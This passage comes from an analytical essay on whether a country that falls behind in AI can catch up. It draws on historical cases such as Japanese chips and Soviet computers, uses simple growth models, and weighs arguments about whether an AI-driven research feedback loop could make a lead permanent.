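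Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. Early in 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in December Tencent named Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. Moves among American firms are more common and probably help Chinese firms indirectly, because a method that several companies know is more likely to leak. The US government could restrict the hiring of foreign researchers or where they work afterwards, but American laboratories depend heavily on people born abroad, many of them in China, and might lose more from such a rule than Chinese firms would.

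Theft is hard to assess because successful thieves stay hidden. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the leader's current capability at once, but the thief would still have to work out how to train the next model. In 2024 RAND researchers described five levels of protection for weights and thought that the highest, meant to stop the most capable governments, was not yet achievable. Strong protection also slows down a company's own researchers, who need to use the weights every day.

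Chinese firms have obtained large amounts of compute despite export controls, through both smuggling and legal renting. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require advanced chips to report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. The American licensing rules of November 2026 are meant to limit renting. Neither measure would affect chips China makes for itself.

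Gan calculates how much some of these measures might delay a follower when the leader has stopped advancing. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as a chip shortage might, lengthens catch-up from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate of spillover lengthens it to 14.9 months. The effect is modest because the follower covers the last part of the distance mostly through its own research, whatever the rate of spillover.

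Halving spillover matters more if the leader keeps improving. In the simple version of Gan's model, halving spillover would slowly double both the gap and the lag. The lag would rise from six months to nine in a little over ten months, and eventually approach 12. If American firms blocked half of all spillover to China and the lag stayed near seven months for a year or two, Chinese developers would probably be relying much less on American knowledge than Gan assumed.

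## What an irrecoverable loss would be, and past claims of one

A loss is irrecoverable if nothing the follower could do would bring it level with the leader within a stated period. A follower that never catches up has not necessarily suffered such a loss, since it might have caught up by acting differently. Anyone who claims that a loss is irrecoverable has to say what the countries are competing in, how long the follower has, and why every option would fail.

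In year four of the earlier example, Brevia is 10 points behind Arden, which gains 5 points a year. Suppose Brevia needs four years to build its own chip factories, the gap stays the same meanwhile, and the factories then let Brevia gain 10 points a year. It would catch up two years after the factories opened, or six years after construction began. If no other option is faster, Brevia's loss is irrecoverable within five years but recoverable within ten.

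| Claim, with a ten-year limit | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Brevia is behind | Its score is lower today |
| Brevia is losing on present policy | It will not draw level in ten years if it carries on as now |
| The loss is costly to reverse | Some option would restore parity in ten years, but at a price Brevia may refuse to pay |
| The loss is irrecoverable | No option would restore parity in ten years, even at the highest price Brevia could pay |

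It is hard to know which options a country has. General Groves's forecast of the Soviet atomic bomb failed partly because Stalin imposed sacrifices that few other governments would have considered. A claim of irrecoverable loss therefore has to cover everything the follower could do, including things it would probably never choose. The leader can also respond. If Arden sped up to 10 points a year when Brevia's factories opened, the factories would stop the gap from growing but would not narrow it.

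Nobody can rule out luck either, such as a political collapse in Arden, so a more sensible claim is that the follower has only a very small chance of reaching parity, perhaps below 5%, even with the best policy. A recovery is strong evidence against this claim, but a failure to recover is much weaker evidence for it, because the follower may have left a good option untried.

### How a loss could become irrecoverable

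The leader might use its advantage to stop the follower before it catches up, by bombing its factories or threatening war unless it gives up. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Iraq responded with a larger secret programme, which ended only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors. A single attack may therefore only delay the follower, unless the leader can prevent it from starting again.

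Increasing returns could also stop a follower from ever catching up. A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as a telephone network does. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can then decide which of two technologies takes the whole market, and that the winner can be the worse one.

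The model in Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) has two types of buyer, who arrive one at a time in random order. Each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Suppose the first type values technology A at 10 and technology B at 6 before anyone has adopted either, and the second type values them the other way round. Every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. If A has *a* users and B has *b*, buyers of the second type give up on B when

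6 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*

Once A is more than 40 users ahead, every new buyer chooses A, and its lead can only grow. B could win in the same way. With these numbers, one of them gets that far ahead after about 1,700 purchases on average.

To rescue B, a government would have to offer the next buyer of the second type a subsidy worth 1 when A was 50 users ahead, 6 when A was 100 ahead, and 96 when A was 1,000 ahead. A small subsidy can therefore change the result early on but not later, a pattern economists call lock-in.

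Arthur assumed that both technologies were open to everyone, and explicitly left out patents and trade secrets. On that assumption, lock-in to a technology does not shut out any country. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999), for example, describes how the American company AT&T licensed the transistor to firms of any nationality for a nominal fee. Japanese firms built an industry on it. For lock-in to exclude a country, a foreign supplier must also control the winning technology. Nvidia's CUDA software may be an example, because much AI code depends on it and Nvidia designs it for its own chips.

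A country can also lose the people and firms it would need to recover. The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), a report by the Pentagon's scientific advisers, described how this might happen to American chipmaking. Few young people train for an industry with no employers at home, and equipment suppliers need chipmakers as customers. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) adds that in some advanced industries innovation depends on moving back and forth between experiments and manufacturing, so a country that stops manufacturing may also become worse at inventing.

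Britain came close to losing its submarine industry in this way. It left such a long gap between orders in the 1990s that many experienced designers had left by the time it needed them. HMS *Astute*, the first of the next class, entered service years late, and American engineers had to help. Britain recovered the skill, but might not have without American help.

Finally, the leader may control an input that the follower cannot make, buy or do without. Groves thought uranium was such an input, but the Soviets found and used poorer ore. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which China cannot buy, are a better candidate. Even so, Chinese chipmakers have produced fairly advanced chips by passing silicon through older machines several times, which costs more and ruins more chips.

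| Route | Signs that it is happening | Signs that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The leader acts first | The leader attacks or threatens the follower's laboratories, and the follower closes them and admits inspectors | The follower carries on, openly or in secret |
| Lock-in | New buyers choose the leading product even when a rival suits them better and costs much less | Buyers switch for a modest discount, or a new generation of products reopens the contest |
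| Lost skills | Factories close, students avoid the field, and well-funded attempts to restart fail | Engineers keep founding new companies |
| Controlled input | The follower's stocks run out, and high prices bring no new supply | Substitutes improve, or smugglers meet the demand |

There are currently signs both that export controls are limiting China's supply of AI chips and that China is getting around them. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out, but smugglers still bring in American chips.

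### Nicolas Chaillan's claim about China

Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, announced his resignation in September 2021. The following month he told the Financial Times that America had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". Faulconbridge reports in *Pentagon Ex-Software Chief Claims China Has Already Won AI Battle* that Chaillan expected China to control everything from media narratives to geopolitics, with or without a war.

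Most of his evidence concerned the Pentagon. In his resignation letter, quoted by The War Zone, he complained that the Pentagon put officers with no experience of information technology in charge of systems for up to four million users. He said he had wasted his time on laptops and basic cloud services, and he described the cyber defences of some government departments as "kindergarten level". He gave less evidence about China, mentioning its larger population, its massive investment in AI, and its companies' obligation to work with the state. Google, he said, was reluctant to help the Pentagon, and Americans held long debates about ethics.

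Chaillan was well placed to judge how slowly the Air Force adopted software, but he had no comparable view of the Chinese armed forces, which may have had just as many unqualified officers in charge of computers. Officials who see their own side's failures every day but mostly hear about a rival's plans can easily overrate the rival.

He retreated within days. "I never said we lost," he wrote in a LinkedIn post reproduced in Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer*. He said he had meant that America would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up. The word "lost" did come from headlines, such as DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). But the Financial Times had quoted him as saying "it is already over in my opinion", which means much the same.

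The clarification changed his claim of irrecoverable loss into a forecast that assumed present policy would continue. The forecast is more consistent with his resignation letter, in which he wrote that America could compete if it became more efficient and innovative, and that he could have fixed the Pentagon's general computing in six months if his superiors had let him.

Raj Iyer, the US Army's chief information officer, told Breaking Defense that Chaillan's assessment was "absolutely not true". He argued that the Pentagon benefited from close ties with industry and allies, while the Chinese worked in isolation and relied on hacking to find out what America had. He thought the only thing they did very well was use AI to control people. Iyer was defending his own department, and his picture of isolated Chinese developers is less credible now that they publish some of the world's most popular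 models. Chaillan replied that Iyer was incompetent and should resign.

An official commission on AI and national security had already taken a more moderate position in 2021, concluding that America's lead was eroding and that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends continued.

| What Chaillan said in October 2021 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China already leads in AI | Almost certainly wrong about the best models; unknown for military AI |
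| China already leads in cyber | Unclear, because both countries hide what they can do |
| The contest is already over | Wrong about AI models, where American firms have led since; unproven elsewhere |
| America will have no chance in 15 years unless it changes course | Nobody can score this before October 2036 |

The public evidence on cyber is mixed. In 2026 tests, Chinese AI models were further behind in hacking than in most other fields. But in 2024 American officials said that Chinese state hackers had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, which supports Chaillan's complaint about weak defences. The breaches do not show that China was ahead, because successful American spying would rarely become public.

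It may never be possible to score the forecast for 2036 clearly. The United States restricted chip sales to China a year after Chaillan spoke. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and the Pentagon began using its models, so one of the obstacles he named is largely gone. If America is still competitive in 2036, he can say that it woke up in time. The forecast would be testable only if he had said which reforms would count as waking up and what he meant by a "fighting chance".

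### The Japanese challenge in chips

Americans had better evidence for their fears about Japanese chips. In February 1987, the Defense Science Board reported that American companies selling memory chips to other firms had gone from nearly the whole world market in DRAM, the standard type, to less than 5% in little more than a decade. Their share of all chips had fallen from almost 60% in 1975 to an estimated 45% or less, slightly below Japan's. American makers of chip equipment had gone from over 90% of their market to under half.

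The board blamed the structure of the two industries more than unfair trade. Japanese chipmakers belonged to large, diverse companies that could keep investing through a recession. They invested about 35% of their sales in factories and equipment, compared with 20% at the American firms. The board thought that a six-month delay could be decisive in DRAM, and that leadership in chip technology would "soon reside abroad" if policy didn't change. It proposed an institute for manufacturing research, with about $200 million a year from the Pentagon, as a remedy. American companies founded a similar body, Sematech, later that year, and the government gave it about half that amount.

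American firms regained the lead in the 1990s. By 1996 they were making 72% of the world's microprocessors and related chips. Intel, which had given up DRAM in the 1980s, earned more from chips in 1998 than the next three companies combined.

American chipmakers recovered largely because demand changed in their favour. Personal computers needed complicated processors, which American firms were good at designing, while Korean firms took much of the DRAM business from Japan. American manufacturing also improved, but it still trailed Japan's. Langlois and Steinmueller report that the share of chips from American factories that worked rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991, by which time Japanese factories had reached 93%. They conclude that luck mattered at least as much as strategy.

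*The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the government more credit, arguing that federal intervention rescued the industry. The effects of intervention and demand are hard to separate, because Sematech and the boom in personal computers came at the same time. But Sematech concentrated on manufacturing, where the Americans were still behind in 1991, so it probably contributed less to the recovery than the change in demand did.

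One of the American chip industry's worst fears was that losing DRAM would make recovery impossible. Japanese firms were ahead in CMOS, a low-power type of chip that they had learned to make well because it suited calculators. CMOS became the best choice for almost everything, and most American companies thought they could learn to improve it only by making DRAM. They ended up learning to improve it by making other kinds of chips.

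There were also signs at the time that American skills were not disappearing. Engineers founded more American chip companies in the mid-1980s than in any earlier period, most of them to design specialised chips. Experts tended to see the many small firms as a weakness, and in 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the industry too "fragmented". Later research, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*, found that this fragmentation had helped the industry recover.

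Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Uncertain Lifeline* reports the board's conclusion that Japan would probably make the next generation of advanced chips. That part of the warning proved right for DRAM. At their peak, Japanese firms had 98% of the market for the four-megabit generation and American firms had 2%, not counting chips that IBM and AT&T made for themselves. American companies have never regained their dominance in memory, but they kept the ability to make it, and Micron of Idaho is now one of the three largest producers.

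The board's broader warning, that American forces would depend on foreign chips, came true later than people expected. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our Endangered Industrial Base* (1987) predicted it within a decade, but in 1997 Intel's American factories were still among the best in the world. The board issued another warning in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005). By then, according to Erwin's *Global industrial trends spell doom for defense*, much of the industry making the most sophisticated chips was overseas, and the suppliers that remained had little interest in the Pentagon as a customer. Today a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American AI data centres. The board was right that leadership in manufacturing could move abroad, but it expected this to happen sooner and Japan to be the main beneficiary.

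### Soviet computers

The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, despite a good start. Its BESM was the fastest computer in Europe when engineers completed it in 1952, and the BESM-6, designed by 1965, could carry out about a million instructions a second. But factories made only 355 BESM-6s in 19 years, and rival ministries built computers that could not share equipment.

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, which already had a lot of software. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists wanted to develop one of the country's own designs instead. The Soviet Union and its allies built more than 15,000 IBM-compatible machines, so copying did help spread computers through their economies.

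The Soviet Union did not catch up with the United States in minicomputers. One that it put into production in 1983 was equivalent to an American one from 11 years before. In Gan's model, a follower that does no research of its own never quite reaches the leader, even if the leader stops advancing, because the spillover from the leader shrinks as the gap closes.

The decision to copy was probably not the main cause of the lag. The fastest American computer of 1964 was already several times as fast as the BESM-6, and Soviet designs would still have faced the Western embargo and unreliable components. Poor chips explain only part of the lag. In 1987 the Defense Science Board put Soviet chips about five years behind American ones, while American intelligence thought the Soviets were up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

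Russia did not recover the position after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian companies designed their own processors but relied on a Taiwanese factory to make the best ones, until sanctions stopped this in 2022. Half a century without recovery does not prove that the position was irrecoverable in 1970, because the Soviet government never put the same effort into its own designs.

### A claim that runs until 2100

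In January 2020 the economist Indermit Gill made a much longer forecast in Brookings' *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world until 2100*. He argued that leapfrogging is "practically impossible" with general-purpose technologies because each one builds on the last, so a country must catch up before it can overtake. Firms needed the working methods they had developed for steam power to make good use of electricity, and computers could not run without electricity.

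This is a reason a follower can't skip stages, but it does not show that the follower can't catch up and overtake. The lead also changed between technologies on Gill's own list, from Britain in steam to the United States and Germany in electricity. If another technology as important as AI appears before 2100, the lead may change again.

Gill also estimated that the time from invention to widespread use had fallen from about 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and 20 for information technology, and he expected it to be about 10 for AI. He concluded that countries needed to invest quickly. But faster adoption could also help followers, which would make a lead of 70 years less likely.

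He bet on the United States. Nobody can begin to score the claim before 2030, and even then people may disagree about who is leading. The claim could be proven false early, for example if the leader in 2030 had clearly lost its position by 2045, but it can't be fully confirmed until the end of the century.

### Chinese researchers on their own chances

In 2026 some of the best-informed people who said China was behind in AI were Chinese. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a discussion held in Beijing on 10 January. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (or Z.ai), said the gap with America might still be widening. He thought China's success with open models had created a false impression, because most of the large American models were closed. Epoch AI's figures at the time supported him, showing that the capability gap had more than doubled between late July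 and the end of December.

Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said there was a 20% chance that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years, and called even that very optimistic. He estimated that America had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said American firms could spend a huge amount of it on next-generation research, while his own team needed most of its compute to deliver what it had promised.

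Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the chance was "quite high". He said China could quickly reproduce anything that someone else had shown to be possible, but it needed better lithography machines and software, more customers willing to pay for business products, and more people willing to work on ideas that might fail. He gave long-term memory as an example of a problem that Chinese researchers tended to avoid because nobody knew whether they could solve it.

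The press made the discussion sound gloomier than it was. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gave Lin's figure as less than 20%. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that China had only a slim chance of catching up, but its summary left out Yao's more hopeful answer. It did mention one analyst's suggestion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips. A country with even a 20% chance of taking the lead within five years is far from having lost it irrecoverably.

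Five months later, in June, Tang sounded much more confident. Elon Musk had predicted that China would probably match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Shen's *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?* reports that Tang replied it "won't take that long". His company, Zhipu, had just released GLM-5.2 and had customers to attract, so he had an incentive to sound confident, just as the speakers in January had an incentive to complain about chips. By August Zhipu claimed that its next model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

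Tang's forecast falls due at the end of 2026, and people may disagree about whether it came true. Shen reports it as a promise to match Fable 5, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* as a promise to match Mythos. Neither version includes an agreed test.

### What these cases can support

The claims about lost leads that people remember are a biased sample. Dramatic forecasts that failed are more memorable because they make good stories, while those that came true soon read like ordinary history. Americans seldom recall the people who correctly predicted the decline of their television manufacturers, for instance. Suppose officials make 100 such claims and 40 come true. If people remember half the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will remember 30 failures and four successes, and may conclude that such claims are right 12% of the time instead of 40%.

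The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Langlois and Steinmueller noticed that public policy writers who had warned about the American chip industry paid little attention when it recovered. Someone who read only the policy literature of the 1980s and 1990s might have thought the industry was still in decline. A useful warning can also look mistaken later because it led people to prevent the loss it predicted.

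These cases show that an industry can lose ground for a decade and then recover, and that a country can stay behind for half a century. They are too few to show how often claims of lost leadership are right, and they were chosen because they are well known. None of the people quoted here showed that every option open to the follower would fail, so none of them established that a loss was irrecoverable, even where the follower never recovered.

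American chipmakers never won back their dominance in DRAM, but they recovered by succeeding with a different product. Judging a country by its share of one product can therefore mislead a forecaster, even one who is right about that product. The same could happen in AI if the most valuable systems turn out to be different from today's language models. Chinese firms would still need advanced chips to build those systems, so Yao's first condition, better lithography machines, is probably the most important to watch.

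## Whether advanced AI could make a lead permanent

American chipmakers recovered from losing DRAM because the next important product suited them better. Some people think a country that fell behind in advanced AI would not get a second chance like this. A better memory chip does little to speed up the invention of the next one, but AI systems could do much of the research that produces better AI systems. If this feedback became strong enough, a country only a few months ahead when the feedback began might never be caught.

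### The case for a permanent lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a country or company has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". It would have to be able to impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on how anyone might gain such an advantage, notes that much thinking about AI policy assumes gaining one is possible.

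*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's reasoning. In several historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A gap that short matters little when progress takes decades. But if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, the leader could finish that transition before its nearest rival had properly started it.

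In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He was unsure whether this would last, but thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make smarter ones. If both countries had such AI, he did not expect parity to be stable, because China might put more of its talent, money and industry into military uses.

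Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further in June 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, he imagined billions of automated scientists, each much smarter than the best human, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. If AI improved that rapidly, he thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and that a country months behind might be "permanently left behind". Both men had money at stake. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, and Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

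Their case depends on five premises:

1. One country automates AI research before any other.
2. Feedback from AI to AI research then widens its lead.
3. Spillover does not close the gap.
4. The leader turns its better AI into military or economic dominance before anyone can stop it.
5. The leader can hold on to that dominance.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion a 33% chance. That would still be alarmingly high for an outcome this serious. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner claimed that the outcome was certain.

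### Automating AI research

American companies have already automated part of their research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to study, and Help Net Security reported that the agents had needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

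AI can do a large share of the work without speeding research up much. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure is probably lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

Independent researchers have found less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish much, but they suggest that judgement is harder to automate than programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in ordinary software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software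 releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article.

This evidence bears on the first two premises. It shows that automation is under way in American companies but includes no comparison with Chinese ones. It also doesn't suggest that automation will happen on a single day, which makes "first" hard to define. But Anthropic's own figures show how much a short lag could matter. A laboratory six months behind Anthropic in August would have been at Anthropic's February level, with AI leading under 1% of the work instead of 26%.

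Amodei's condition that China be unable to get millions of chips is already doubtful. ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s, including chips it rents abroad, though many companies share them. Aschenbrenner thought China had a clear path to competing, by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and stealing American methods. He expected electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips would. China has so far had plenty of electricity but too few chips, which is why the American lead in compute has held up better than he feared.

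### How feedback could widen a gap

Faster research does not necessarily make a lead keep growing. Suppose both countries' models double in ability every year and the follower is six months behind. The leader's models are then always 1.41 times (the square root of two) as capable as the follower's. If ability doubled every month instead, a six-month lead would make them 64 times as capable, but that ratio would also stay constant.

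The ratio grows if progress itself keeps accelerating. Suppose that research speeds up in proportion to the ability of the AI doing it, and that each doubling of ability takes the same amount of research. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes six and the third takes three, and all later doublings would fit within two years of the start. Ability grows in proportion to

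1 / (T − t)

where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. A follower that takes the same path six months later has an ability of 1/(T − t + 0.5), with time in years. The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of

1 + 0.5 / (T − t)

| Time left before T | How many times ahead the leader is |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 7 |
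| 1 week | 27 |

The calendar lag is six months in every row. A government that tracked only this lag would miss that a barely noticeable lead had become enormous.

Progress cannot become infinite, so it must slow down at some point. Suppose that no AI can exceed the level the leader reaches one month before T. The leader's level is then seven times the follower's, but the leader stops there while the follower keeps accelerating. The ratio falls to four after three months and two after five, and the follower catches up after six. A higher ceiling would make the largest ratio bigger, but the follower would still catch up six months after the leader stopped. With a ceiling, the leader therefore has a few months to use its temporary lead to do something that lasts.

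Acceleration also depends on how quickly research gets harder. In the example, each doubling takes the same amount of research. If each took 1.5 times as much as the last, progress would still accelerate, with doublings after 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each took twice as much, every doubling would take 12 months and growth would be exponential. If each took more than twice as much, progress would slow even with AI doing the research. Nobody has reliably measured how quickly research gets harder when AI does most of it.

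Experiments are another bottleneck because they need compute. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. AI that did the first half 100 times as fast would make research only 1.98 times as fast overall, and even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. People who expect strong feedback reply that better researchers would choose smaller and more informative experiments. AI might also design better chips, but manufacturing them would take months at least.

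Measurements of AI progress don't yet show continuous acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. But most of that speed-up came before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research, so the reasoning models introduced in 2024 are a likelier cause than feedback from AI speeding up its own development. If that feedback is becoming important, both rates of progress should keep rising in 2027.

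### Whether a follower could keep up by copying

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a contribution to Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom that new technologies usually spread before anyone can use them to dominate the world. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and he thought a sudden jump of that size was unlikely. A large country would need a much smaller jump because it starts with far more of the world's resources. Christiano later agreed that a major power could pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily.

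Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could give someone a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a 30-year technological lead had been enough for such an advantage since the industrial revolution. If AI sped up progress 10 to 100 times, a lead of between three years and about four months would be enough, and leads of that length are common.

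He later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. A follower that discovers 10 ideas a year needs three years to close a gap of 30 ideas. If everyone works ten times as fast, the follower closes the same gap in less than four months. The leader would then need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

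Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public discoveries instead, that would be like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance would still grow slightly, but the gap in seconds would shrink dramatically. His correction therefore matters most when the leader makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. American companies make a large share of AI discoveries, so the correction weakens the case for a lasting American lead less than it weakens the case for a lead by one small company.

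Secrecy would be hard to maintain because knowledge of American models already reaches Chinese developers in several ways. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that rivals can also buy chips or robots and take them apart.

Trade would spread new technology too. AI that can do any intellectual work still needs factories, machines and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. The German manufacturers would then make the new robots in their own factories and use them to build more. The American government could forbid such sales, but it would give up much of the income from its companies' lead.

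Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that copying takes human engineers months, however fast the leader is moving. If the leader's technology were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, a copy that took six months would be 50 years out of date. Leaks would also be rarer, because AI systems would replace the employees whom spies now recruit. He thought that even a small country with a head start of some months could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

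Davidson answered that followers would have their own capable AI, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo thought that AI six months behind would be far too slow at copying. They disagree largely about how good the second-best AI would be at that moment, which neither can measure yet. In Gan's model of catching up, the lag could stay below eight months however fast the leader moved, but if the leader moved at 100 times the normal speed, that lag could still amount to more than 60 years of ordinary progress.

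Theft could close the gap faster than copying. In the accelerating example, the leader is ahead by a factor of 14 two weeks before T. If the follower had stolen the leader's model two weeks earlier and only now got it running, the leader would be ahead by only a factor of two. The follower would also need enough compute to use the model. Aschenbrenner himself considered theft from American laboratories trivially easy for China in 2024, and expected it to erase the American lead unless security improved drastically.

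### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson also asks whether the leader could dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing faster. Ordinary economic growth would not be enough. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, one that is eight times as large as the other will still be eight times as large in a century.

He expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. Countries could then spend their output on building more workers, who would produce more output. In the Forethought analysis, a country's output grows as

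Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its initial output and k is the same for every country. This is the same kind of accelerating growth as in the example of AI research, except that a country with larger output starts with a higher growth rate. For instance, suppose that one economy begins at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while another begins at 50 and grows by 1.5%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
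|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 32 | 2,500 | 96 | 26 |

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with everyone else, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, or allies who bring it above half.

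Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share is 25% and cannot rise eightfold, so he probably means roughly that American output would rise eightfold relative to everyone else's, which would bring the share to 73%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. China could also pass half if it led in AI, especially if building the most advanced systems required a huge industrial effort.

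No country can make everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to reproduce ASML's lithography machines before it could make advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if output doubled at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms. All this assumes that its leaders would accept a large temporary loss in return for dominance later.

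He thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts the United States would do this to fellow democracies, because it would make Americans poorer and conflict with their values. It might happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies tried to leave authoritarian countries behind. He also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by much.

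Potential members of such a bloc would have reason to hesitate. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them joined together and outgrew the other 49, 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join, though a shared ideology or a strong central government could prevent a later split.

This would be much harder for a single company. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would overtake it in that time only if its machines doubled in number every month, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, his estimate for the period just after AI matches human workers, it would need almost nine years. He now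 thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because the company would by then have had time to develop much better AI.

### Turning a lead into military power

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage.

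Military technology would have to advance 60 times as fast as normal for a six-month lead to be worth 30 years. Designing weapons that quickly might be possible, but armed forces would also have to build them and learn to use them. A slow armed force can lose a lead of months before it fields anything, as the earlier comparison of American and Chinese military programmes showed. Iraq was also an unusually easy opponent. It had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition bombed its forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack.

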